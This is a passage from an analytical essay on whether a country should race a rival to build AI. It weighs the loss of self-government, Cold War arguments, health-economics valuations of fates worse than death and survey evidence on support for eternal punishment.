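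Comparisons between countries cover more serious losses of freedom, but their results conflict. Loriente (2025), in *Democracy Does Cause Happiness*, used surveys from more than 110 countries and found that people who had lived under democracy for longer were more satisfied. They were also richer and healthier, so some of their satisfaction may have come from wealth and health, which a generous foreign ruler could also provide. *The impact of varieties of democracy on subjective well-being*, which covers 144 countries, also finds that democracy raises life satisfaction.

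*Impact of episodes of regime transformation on subjective well-being* follows countries before and after they gained or lost democracy, and finds no clear effect of either change on well-being. It controls for income, which makes it more relevant to people who will be rich in any case. But it includes only 18 moves towards democracy and 22 away from it between 2005 and 2021, so it could easily miss a moderate effect.

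How much people mind being ruled by others may depend on what they value. Barbalat and Franck (2025), in *Effect of emancipative values on life satisfaction across different levels of democracy*, found that people who cared more about freedom and equality were less satisfied with life in less democratic countries. In more democratic countries, these values made no significant difference to life satisfaction. A teacher who had spent her life in a democracy might therefore suffer more from foreign rule than average life satisfaction in the world's autocracies would suggest.

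### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks domination is bad even if it never makes anyone's life less pleasant. His example is a slave whose kind master lets her do as she likes. Pettit thinks she is plainly not free, because she can do as she likes only while her master is in a good mood. He therefore rejects the definition of freedom as nobody interfering with you, since it would count her as free.

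Pettit builds on an argument by Isaiah Berlin. Berlin noticed that if freedom meant being able to do what you wanted, a prisoner could free himself by ceasing to want to leave his cell. He concluded that freedom depends on how many doors are open to you, including those you don't want to go through. Pettit then imagines a prisoner who flatters a doorkeeper into leaving every door open. He argues that if a prisoner cannot free himself by changing what he wants, he cannot free himself by flattery either. To be free, the prisoner needs the doors to stay open whatever the doorkeeper wants.

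On Pettit's view, a country that gained dominance through AI would dominate the losers even if it left them alone. He thinks a government can tax people without dominating them if they can effectively challenge and control what it does. The losers could not control the winner, so their newspapers might avoid criticising it and their ministers might ask what it wanted before deciding anything.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the older idea of freedom, reply that it already explains what is wrong here. A slave who has to flatter her master is not free to both insult him and keep her other options. If he would let her do anything, including insult him, and would almost certainly never change his mind, she would be about as free as anyone else. Another critic, Thomas Simpson, points out that any group strong enough to protect people from a master could itself become their master, so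 perhaps nobody can be free in Pettit's sense.

Simpson's objection has a parallel in the AI race. If the winner's own citizens could not control its army of machines, they would not be free in Pettit's sense either, so domination would add little to the difference between winning and losing.

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, given as European empires were breaking up, Berlin observed that people may prefer harsh rule by one of their own to kinder rule by foreigners. He thought they wanted recognition as equals, which foreign officials, however considerate, did not give them. But he refused to call this recognition liberty, because a ruler from one's own nation can be just as oppressive. If Berlin is right, a winner that kept all the real power would still hurt people less by leaving local governments in place than by sending governors.

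Welfarists, who think that only people's well-being matters in itself, can accept most of this as a description of what people feel, but they deny that anything is lost if nobody's life goes worse. Those who equate well-being with happiness would say that a teacher who was perfectly happy under foreign rule had lost nothing. Others think life goes better when you get what you want, even if you never find out. They would say she had lost something if she wanted her country to govern itself and wrongly believed it did.

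Welfarists can also explain why the kind master troubles us. Real masters often turned cruel, or died and left their slaves to someone worse, so we may find it hard to imagine a master who is certain to stay kind, even when a philosopher asks us to. Much of what seems wrong with domination may be the danger that the ruler will change its mind. If we have already counted that danger, we risk counting it again when we treat domination as a separate loss.

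Someone who agrees with Pettit will still think that people who are rich but dominated have lost something. But his theory doesn't determine how much risk of death would be worth taking to avoid domination. Death removes every option, while a dominated person can still marry, read and see her friends. So even someone who cared only about freedom would have a reason to think that life under a kind master was better than an AI disaster.

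### What Ukrainians would risk to avoid Russian rule

Researchers in Ukraine have asked people how many deaths they would accept to avoid foreign rule. Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026), in *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, surveyed 2,580 people in unoccupied parts of the country between December 2024 and January 2025, repeating an experiment from July 2022. Each person saw four pairs of imaginary strategies for the war and chose one from each pair, entering the answers privately on a tablet. The researchers put the strategies together at random from five features. Half of the respondents saw strategies for the next year, with these possibilities:

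| Feature | Mildest | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political outcome | Full autonomy | Neutrality, with no chance of joining the EU or NATO | A Russian-controlled government |
| Land given up | None | Crimea | Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk |
| Civilian deaths | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Military deaths | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Risk of a Russian nuclear strike | 5% | 10% | 45% |

The other half saw strategies for the next three months, with at most 24,000 military deaths and a 15% nuclear risk.

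People were about 31 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy that led to a Russian-controlled government than one that led to full autonomy. Giving up Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk reduced support by about 12 points. When the two strategies differed in their political outcome or in the land given up, the effects of deaths and nuclear risk were below 6 points. When these were the same, people paid much more attention to deaths and nuclear risk, so they had not simply ignored them. The much higher military death tolls in the one-year version did not make people noticeably more willing to accept Russian control.

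Dill and colleagues conclude that Ukrainians reject Russian control whatever the cost, but this is a general pattern with exceptions. When people could avoid a Russian-controlled government, about 76% did so, compared with 79% in 2022. Ethnic Russians and people more affected by the war were less opposed to concessions.

"At any cost" also covers only the death tolls presented in the experiment. An *e* of 0.27 means a person would accept a 27% risk of death to live in a world where their own side won instead of under the rival. The lowest and highest death tolls in the table differ by 138,000, or about 0.5% of the roughly 30 million people in government-held Ukraine. Accepting those extra deaths to avoid Russian control implies an *e* above about 0.005. It could be far higher, but nobody asked respondents whether they would accept eight million deaths, which is about 27% of that population.

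The nuclear question might imply a much higher *e*. If respondents thought a nuclear strike would kill everyone in Ukraine, accepting a 45% risk instead of 5% implies an *e* of at least 0.4. If they imagined one bomb on a military base, it implies very little. The description mentioned only a strike, so respondents could have read it either way.

These respondents also had reason to expect harsh treatment under Russian rule. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank in Washington, describes how Russia indoctrinates children, conscripts Ukrainian civilians and imprisons people in the territory it occupies. OSW's *A grim reality and a brighter future* attributes Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war partly to fear of occupation. The experiment therefore does not show how much they would give up for self-government if they expected Russia to make them rich and leave them alone.

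More recent polls suggest that Ukrainians distinguish between ending the war and submitting to Russia. Gallup's *Ukrainians Sour on U.S. Leadership* (2026) reports that 66% wanted negotiations to end the war as soon as possible and 24% wanted to fight until victory, nearly the reverse of 2022. But Interfax-Ukraine's *Majority of Ukrainians oppose ceding Donbas for security guarantees* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 61% still completely rejected giving up all of Donbas in return for security guarantees. A month earlier, 69% would have accepted a frozen front line if Ukraine did not legally recognise its losses and kept moving towards the EU and NATO, according to Dovhaniuk's *Poll* (2026).

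Many Ukrainians seem to care more about control of their own foreign policy than about land. When a poll reported by the Kyiv Post made people choose between the two, 45% preferred to give up some occupied land, while 26% preferred to recover all of it but disarm and stay neutral. The rest did not know. People also want to make such decisions themselves. UNN's *72% of Ukrainians believe that territorial concessions should be decided* describes a November poll in which 72% wanted a referendum on any loss of territory.

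The value people place on freedom in answers like these can change. The share of Ukrainians willing to endure the war for as long as necessary rose from 48% in April 2026 to 61% by early August (Aris, 2026, *Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war rebounds to 61%, KIIS poll finds*). People at war may also want to sound brave, punish the invader or honour those who have already died, and they face no consequences for choosing a strategy on a tablet. The polls leave out the millions who went abroad. People's actions can differ too. Many Ukrainians volunteered to fight in 2022, while others have since gone to great lengths to avoid conscription.

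### Hong Kong and Puerto Rico

Hong Kong and Puerto Rico show what happens when people in fairly prosperous places have limited control over their government. Hong Kong's annual GDP is more than $50,000 per person. In June 2020, after huge protests, Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. The next year it cut the number of directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90, and had officials vet all the candidates. In 2024 a court jailed 45 people for four to ten years for their part in an unofficial primary in which about 600,000 people voted.

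Most people in Hong Kong kept their homes and jobs, but more than 150,000 moved to Britain under a visa scheme that opened in 2021. Some of them left good careers for lower-paid work. Their willingness to do so is stronger evidence of what they valued than a survey answer would be. But they also gained safety from arrest and different schools for their children, so their decision doesn't show how much they valued political rights alone.

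Surveys show less change. In the *World Happiness Report*, people in Hong Kong rated their lives at about 5.5 out of 10 on average, both just before the security law and in the 2025 edition. The pandemic makes the two periods hard to compare, some of the unhappiest people had left, and others may have been afraid to answer honestly.

Hong Kong is a poor match for the losers of an AI race. It was a British colony until 1997 and has never fully governed itself. Beijing also regards the city as part of China and saw its protests as a threat to the Communist Party. A secure winner might care much less about protests in a distant country, but it might also leave people with nowhere else to go.

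Puerto Ricans are American citizens, but those who live on the island cannot vote for president and have no voting member of Congress. In 1996 Congress decided to phase out a tax break that had attracted many factories to the island. The tax break ended in 2006, and the economy shrank for most of the next decade. In 2016, after the island's government ran out of money, Congress created a board that could overrule the government's budgets. The island's own borrowing and other factors contributed to the slump, but ending the tax break also made residents poorer, and they had no vote on that decision.

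Even so, in Puerto Rico's 2024 vote, which did not offer the existing arrangement, nearly 60% chose US statehood. The rest chose some form of independence, mostly with close ties to Washington. The majority seem to want an equal say in the larger country more than a government entirely their own, which does not quite fit Berlin's account.

No territory combines the wealth Drexler imagines with a ruler that nobody can check. The United States, which rules Puerto Rico, is a democracy bound by a constitution, and any Puerto Rican can gain a full vote by moving to Florida. A typical household on the island also earns less than half as much as one in Mississippi, the poorest state.

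### If the ruler had shaped her contentment

Suppose that after ten years the schoolteacher says she is happy with foreign rule. She may have discovered that politics mattered less to her than she had thought, or the winner's AI may have changed her mind by talking to her every day. Amodei thinks such an AI could persuade many people of almost anything.

Rulers have changed what people believe about them with methods much cruder than AI. Davide Cantoni and colleagues studied a new politics curriculum that China introduced in different provinces in different years. They surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and found that those who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more and thought China more democratic. This was true even though these were some of the best students in the country and many probably knew what the books were for. The books did not change every attitude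 the government wanted to change.

If, as Barbalat and Franck's result suggests, people who value freedom are less satisfied in undemocratic countries, a ruler could make them more satisfied either by giving them more freedom or by teaching them not to want it. A happiness survey might show the same improvement in both cases.

Sen distrusts this kind of contentment. He argues that people who have long been poor or oppressed may learn to want very little, and that this doesn't make their lives good. A hedonist would answer that happiness is just as pleasant whatever caused it, and that a ruler who made people happy by persuasion would have done them a favour. That answer is harder to accept if the ruler used a drug instead.

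But everybody's values come from somewhere. Democracies also teach children to approve of their own system of government, and few people think this makes an adult's satisfaction with democracy worthless. One possible test is whether a person who is content under a ruler would still be content if she knew exactly how the ruler had changed her mind. That would rule out contentment based on lies, but not contentment produced by persuasion so thorough that she approved of the persuasion too.

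A citizen deciding today whether her country should race its rival to build AI has to rely on the values she has now. If she thinks losing her wish for self-government would damage her, she should give little weight to the prospect of being happy once that wish is gone. Her daughter, raised under the new rulers and taught in their schools, might sincerely disagree.

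## Whether outcomes worse than death belong in the calculation

During the Cold War, people in the West argued about whether Soviet rule would be worse than a nuclear war. An AI race raises a similar question. A citizen who thought life under the rival would be worse than death would have an enmity *e* above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues' race model does not allow.

### Soviet rule or nuclear war

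In 1958 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell said that if the Soviet Union refused to agree to controlled nuclear disarmament, the West should disarm alone, even if this led to communist domination. The American philosopher Sidney Hook attacked him in the political magazine *The New Leader*, and they argued there for several months.

Russell thought that tyranny, unlike extinction, would not be permanent. He wrote that Genghis Khan had been as bad as Stalin, but that his grandson Kublai Khan ruled over a flourishing Chinese civilisation. Hook replied that if the West announced it would rather surrender than fight, Soviet leaders would have no reason to settle for less. He thought the West would probably never have to fight if it was prepared to. He also denied that survival mattered more than anything else, because people who would do anything to stay alive would betray anyone.

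Russell and Hook disagreed partly about facts. Russell expected a nuclear war to kill nearly everyone, and Hook was much less sure. Russell was right that Soviet dominance would end. A Pole who was 20 in 1958 could vote in a contested election at 51. But the West had stayed armed, as Hook wanted, so nobody found out how long communist rule would have lasted without a rival.

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers published a book on the atomic bomb in the same year. He thought humanity might have to risk its existence in a nuclear war to stay free, because totalitarian rule threatened everything that made life worth living. That argument depends on what totalitarian rule is like for most people. Millions of people under Soviet dominance married, had children and queued for better flats, which suggests they thought their lives were worth living.

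Most Americans sided with Hook. In 1961 Gallup asked people whether, if they had to decide, they would fight an all-out nuclear war or live under communist rule. About 81% chose war and 6% chose communist rule. In the early 1980s, pollsters asked Western Europeans whether war was now so horrible that it was better to accept Russian domination than to risk war, or whether it was better to fight in defence of their country. Clear majorities in Britain and West Germany preferred to fight.

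Neither question asked people to choose certain death. Around the time of the 1961 poll, about half of Americans told Gallup that they had an even chance or better of living through a nuclear war. Someone who gave herself an even chance and still chose war had an *e* of at least 0.5, which is high but well short of 1. The European question mentioned only a risk of war, so its answers imply an even lower minimum. And like the Ukrainians who chose strategies on a tablet, the respondents risked nothing by giving a brave answer.

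### Two ways to compare the disasters

In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka considered what a country should do if it could not put reliable numbers on the dangers of nuclear war and Soviet domination. He assumed that disarming was more likely to lead to Soviet domination than deterrence was to lead to nuclear war. He argued that if the two disasters were roughly the same size, the country should choose the policy with the smaller chance of any disaster, which favoured keeping its nuclear weapons.

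In 1982, Douglas Lackey, another philosopher, compared the policies by how many people each could be expected to kill. He concluded that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons, because a war between two nuclear powers would kill far more people than an attack on a disarmed one. Kavka replied that Lackey had underestimated the dangers of disarming.

Suppose disarmament carried a 30% chance of Soviet domination and deterrence carried a 5% chance of nuclear war. Kavka's rule favours deterrence. If we weigh each disaster by how bad it is, deterrence is better only if domination is more than a sixth as bad as war. A person who thought life under Soviet rule would be drab but bearable could reasonably judge it less bad than that.

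Kavka's rule gives an even clearer answer in the earlier example of an AI race. Racing leads to an AI disaster 20% of the time and to a safe victory for the rival 40% of the time, a combined 60%. Conceding always leads to one or the other. The rule therefore favours racing, but only if a rival's victory is comparable to an AI disaster, which is the point in dispute.

### Choosing for oneself and for everyone

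A soldier who would rather die than surrender risks his own life, but a government that risks an AI disaster also risks the lives of children, foreigners and people who disagree with it. In a nuclear war, the 6% who told Gallup they would accept communist rule would have died alongside everyone else. Kenyans and Peruvians would have died too, as would the rival's own citizens, many of whom would have welcomed its victory.

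Oppression is also easier to recover from than extinction. People under a cruel government may outlive it, or find that it treats them better than they feared. If an AI disaster killed everyone, no one could find out that they had been too pessimistic about life under a rival.

In *The totalitarian threat*, Bryan Caplan notes that about three quarters of Cambodians were still alive after three years under the Khmer Rouge, but he suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. The duration matters a great deal because the comparison adds up the lives of people not yet born. If those lives were slightly worse than nothing, enough generations of them would add up to something worse than extinction, even if no one's life were terrible, but if they were slightly better than nothing, survival would be better.

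### Putting a number on a life worse than death

For decades, health economists have tried to measure how bad a life can be, using a scale on which a year in full health is worth 1 and being dead is worth 0. They describe people's health with questionnaires such as the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. They then ask the public how much life they would give up to avoid each state of health.

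For the older UK scores, which date from the early 1990s, interviewers asked people to imagine living in a state for ten years. Some states seemed so bad that people said they would rather die immediately, as *A uniform Time Trade Off method* explains. The interviewers then offered those people a mixture of *y* years in the bad state followed by *x* years in full health, adding up to ten. If someone found this mixture exactly as good as dying at once, the value *v* of the state followed from:

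*yv* + *x* = 0, so *v* = −*x*/*y*

A person who would accept five bad years in return for five healthy ones gave the state a value of −1, while someone who would accept only three bad months, even with nine years and nine months of health to follow, gave it −39. A few answers as low as −39 could outweigh everyone else's, so the researchers rescaled the negative values to be no lower than −1.

In *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) produced new scores from 1,200 interviews. Their method puts ten years of full health before the bad years and asks how many healthy years people would give up to avoid the bad ones. People can give up no more than ten, so the lowest possible answer is again −1.

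The worst state on the questionnaire includes extreme pain, extreme anxiety or depression, and being unable to wash or dress. It scores −0.594 in the older UK set and −0.567 in the new one, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary of the new study. NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new scores, as ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* reports.

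Other studies give different values, so the closeness of these two numbers doesn't establish a stable fact about human preferences. *Valuing health-related quality of life*, an earlier set of scores for England, gave the worst state only −0.285. It rated 5.1% of states as worse than dead, compared with over a third in the older UK set. Part of the difference comes from how researchers ask the questions and model the answers. *Drop Dead* (2020) argues that setting the zero at "dead" was an arbitrary choice that makes such studies harder to conduct and interpret. Health economists could perhaps use a different zero, but a citizen deciding whether to risk an AI disaster still has to compare life with death.

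### Whether people in those states would rather be dead

Most people in these interviews are imagining someone else's illness. Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018), in *People in states worse than dead*, instead studied people living in such states, using a postal survey of Swedes aged 65 and over with 6,611 usable replies. By the older UK scores, 1.8% of respondents were in a state worse than dead.

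About 45% of that group said they were happy or fairly happy. About a third said they were fairly to very satisfied with life, and fewer than 15% said they were very dissatisfied. Bernfort and colleagues did not ask whether they would rather be dead, but concluded that most would probably not say so.

The group had only 115 people, and the sickest may not have been able to return the form, so few respondents may have been in the very worst state. Still, the study gives good reason to distrust outsiders' judgments that a life is not worth living. Sick people often adapt, and they may have grandchildren, friends or a garden that the questionnaire doesn't cover. Someone imagining life under a foreign government may make the same mistake by focusing on the secret police, when she would spend most of her day on ordinary things like work and dinner.

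But none of these Swedes had a torturer trying to stop them from adapting. Their answers suggest that fates worse than death are rarer than healthy people think, but cannot show that there are none. Many people would rather die at once than be severely tortured for a week and then die.

### How dominance could lead to extreme suffering

A victor that wanted only obedience, land or money would have no use for extreme suffering once it was secure. A victor would inflict such suffering only if it wanted suffering for its own sake or still had some other reason to inflict it after winning.

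A ruler might enjoy cruelty. In 2020 David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued that people with sadistic, psychopathic and narcissistic traits are unusually likely to seek power, and that some of them, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, get it. Althaus, in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, adds that future technology could let such people satisfy their wish to hurt others on a much larger scale, without needing to recruit torturers.

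Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people into confessing to imaginary treason. Nearly all of them lived under his own government, and many had served it as officials. This suggests that a sadistic ruler would be most dangerous to people close to him, including those on the winning side. A schoolteacher in a distant country might never attract his attention, although automated surveillance and police would make it much easier for him to hurt people he had never met.

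Other rulers might think it just to make people suffer. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues worry about people who believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and who count anyone outside their creed or party as a wrongdoer. The creed could be religious, although Christianity and Islam both leave it to God to condemn people to hell. It could also be political, with "traitors" or "counterrevolutionaries" in place of sinners.

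A government might also threaten to make prisoners suffer unless its rival surrendered. If the rival refused, the government might carry out the threat to make its next one believable. Althaus and colleagues think fanatics' threats are especially believable, because everyone knows they consider their enemies evil. A power that already dominated the world would have nobody left to bargain with, so this danger is greatest during the contest for dominance, or in a world where several hostile powers survive. Racing for dominance could increase it.

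Finally, a victor could make cruelty much worse, whatever its motive, by keeping people alive against their will. Death has always limited how long anyone can suffer. Governments have force-fed prisoners on hunger strike for more than a century, and advanced medicine could make this kind of control far more complete. If it also stopped ageing, a punishment could last for centuries.

All of this is possible, but there is very little evidence about how likely it is. Even in Xinjiang, where some former camp prisoners describe torture, the Chinese Communist Party apparently aimed to make Uyghurs obedient and more like other Chinese citizens.

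### A survey about eternal punishment

Althaus and colleagues carried out the survey mentioned earlier, in which roughly 16 to 19% of Chinese respondents and 10 to 14% of Americans consistently supported eternal punishment. They questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the answers of 1,084, excluding those who failed attention checks, did not say they had answered honestly, gave an impossible age, or gave percentages that badly contradicted each other.

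Respondents saw statements about punishing forever people who are evil or deserve it. The researchers counted someone as a consistent supporter only if she agreed with the statement, answered "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of the world's people deserved it.

| Statement, shortened | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
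|---|---|---|
| If hell didn't exist, we should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system that makes deserving people suffer forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

People who wanted to create hell tended to score higher on a test of sadism, though the correlation was only 0.25.

Readers quickly questioned the data. One pointed to a table where a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal pain. The researchers explained that the table included people who had failed the checks, and the figure was 10% among those who passed. The reader replied that if so many Chinese respondents had answered carelessly, even those who passed were probably less reliable than the Americans. Pakistan had the lowest pass rate, at 13%.

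The researchers' best defence is that careless people would rarely meet all three conditions. "Forever" was the last of 11 options, so someone clicking at random would qualify only about 4% of the time. They also report that the share of consistent supporters hardly changed when they restored the excluded people. Anyone who always picked the highest option would qualify every time, but the check for contradictory percentages should have removed them from the smaller sample.

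Even careful respondents may not have meant their answers. Althaus and colleagues suggest that some people were rushing to earn more per hour and thought the question asked whether they were for or against evil people. Pollsters also recruited respondents online, so they do not represent their countries. The survey therefore does not show that one in six Chinese rulers would create a hell.

The survey is even less informative about the losers of an AI race. Defeat would lead to that fate only if the ruler sincerely held this view, regarded foreigners as evil, and kept enough power to act on it without anyone stopping him.

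### How bad a 1% chance would have to be

Suppose a citizen values death at 0, life after her own side's victory at 1 and ordinary subordinate life under the rival at 0.6. Her *e* is then 0.4, so racing is already the better choice for her in the earlier example if its risk of disaster is at most about 29%.

Now suppose defeat also carries a 1% chance of a fate worth *x*. Losing is then worth:

0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × *x* = 0.594 + 0.01*x*

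This falls below 0 only if *x* is below about −59. At that point her *e* passes 1, conceding is worth nothing to her, and racing is the better choice even at a 99% risk of disaster.

| Chance of the worse fate after defeat | Value at which losing is no better than death |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.6 |
| 10% | −5.4 |
| 1% | −59 |
| 0.1% | −599 |
| 0.01% | −5,999 |

If the fate were as bad as the worst state in the new UK scores, losing would be worse than death only if the chance of that fate were above 51%. A 1% chance would raise her *e* only from 0.40 to 0.41.

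A value of −59 is outside the scale health economists use. In the older UK interviews, before any rescaling, a person would have reached it by refusing more than two months in a state even if nine years and ten months of full health followed. Many people might well refuse that if the state were severe torture. *Survey Results* (2016), a post by Scott Alexander about whether people prefer suffering or oblivion, describes disagreements over such questions as clashes between basic intuitions, so there may be no figure that everyone could accept.

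How long the suffering lasts matters as much. Suppose 1 stands for 50 good years. If every year were as bad as a good year is good, a life would have to last almost 3,000 years to reach −59. Over 50 years, each day would have to be bad enough to cancel about 59 good days. If the suffering lasted one year and ended in death, each day would have to cancel about eight good years. So anyone who puts the fate at −59 is assuming either extraordinary pain that goes on for decades or technology that makes people live much longer.

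North Korea gives some idea of the chance of such an outcome under a very cruel government. A United Nations inquiry estimated in 2014 that 80,000 to 120,000 people were in its political prison camps, about 0.4% of a population of about 26 million. If there were a 20% chance that defeat led to a regime like this, a citizen's chance of being in a camp at a given time would be about 0.08%. More people would pass through the camps over a lifetime, but many would not stay for life.

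In that case, ordinary misery outside the camps would matter more than the camps. If life outside the camps were worth 0.2, a 20% chance of living under such a regime would lower the value of losing by 0.08. The camps would lower it by about another 0.05, even if being in one were worth −59. Losing would still be worth about 0.47, far better than death.

The possibility of a terrible fate can affect the decision even if defeat as a whole remains better than death. A citizen who valued subordinate life at 0.8 would have an *e* of 0.2 and would prefer to concede. A 1% chance of a fate worth about −6 would raise her *e* to 0.27, where racing becomes the better choice.

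The 1% can also mean two different things. Each loser might independently face a 1% chance of the fate, so that about one in a hundred suffers it. Or there might be a 1% chance that everyone suffers it, and otherwise nobody does. A citizen thinking only of herself would treat these alike. A government should be more hesitant to risk an AI disaster in the first case, because the disaster would kill 99 people who would have had bearable lives for each one spared.

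### Whether to count, discount or cap such fates

Leaving outcomes worse than death out of the calculation would mean giving them a probability of zero, which nobody can justify. Governments have tortured people on a huge scale, and a dominant ruler would face fewer obstacles than any of them did. A 1% risk is also large by ordinary standards, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely.

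But the 1% is invented, and the conclusion depends almost completely on it. Nothing in the survey or in the history of conquest lets anyone distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance, yet using 0.01% instead changes the required value from −59 to about −6,000. If there is no limit to how bad a fate can be, a person can always imagine one bad enough to make up for a lower probability.

Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising a huge reward. The man thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger keeps raising the reward until the expected gain outweighs the loss of the wallet. An adviser who wanted a country to race could likewise describe defeat as worse and worse until even a tiny chance of it seemed to justify racing.

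One response is to ignore possibilities below some tiny probability. This avoids Pascal's mugging, but it would not exclude a real 1% chance, and it gives odd results when a danger could arise in many ways, each below the threshold but together above it. It seems better to discount an outcome because the evidence for it is poor than because its probability is small.

Another response is to set a floor on the value of any fate. With a floor of −1, which health economists use, a 1% chance of the worst fate lowers the value of losing from 0.6 to 0.584. With a floor of −10, the value falls to 0.494. Some limit is plausible, since a human brain can probably feel only so much pain and people now live for only so long. But health economists chose −1 for convenience. A floor also implies that doubling the length of a bad enough fate makes it no worse, and the person suffering it would surely disagree.

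People who count outcomes worse than death should also count extremely good ones, or they will always make defeat look worse than it is. If medicine could keep a prisoner alive for 3,000 years, a generous victor might use it to give the losers 3,000 good years. A 1% chance of that would roughly cancel a 1% chance of an equally long punishment.

### If one's own side did it

The winner's government might also inflict such fates on foreigners or its own citizens, though the risk seems to depend on the type of government. Althaus and colleagues attribute 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes and less than 3% to democracies. They admit that many of their classifications are uncertain, and deaths are only a rough guide to suffering. But a difference that large gives people in democracies some reason to think a totalitarian rival would be more dangerous than their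 own side.

In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian sociologist objected that democracies have supported atrocities in other countries. In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in an anti-communist purge, with encouragement and intelligence from Western governments. A co-author of the post agreed that this was horrible, but blamed fanatical anti-communism and said the United States had violated its own principles. Another commenter pointed out that Marxists defend communism in the same way.

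The author argues more convincingly that courts, elections and a free press help democracies discover and correct their crimes. That is a real advantage, although it came much too late for the Indonesians who died. The advantage would also be weaker after a victory won through AI if a small group controlled the machines.

Suppose the chance of a fate worth −59.4 is 1% whichever side wins. For the citizen in the example, losing is then worth 0 and winning about 0.4. The gap between them is about the same as before she considered this fate, but both are now much closer in value to death. If the chance after her own side's victory were above about 1.7%, victory would be worse than death, and by this calculation she should not want anyone to succeed.
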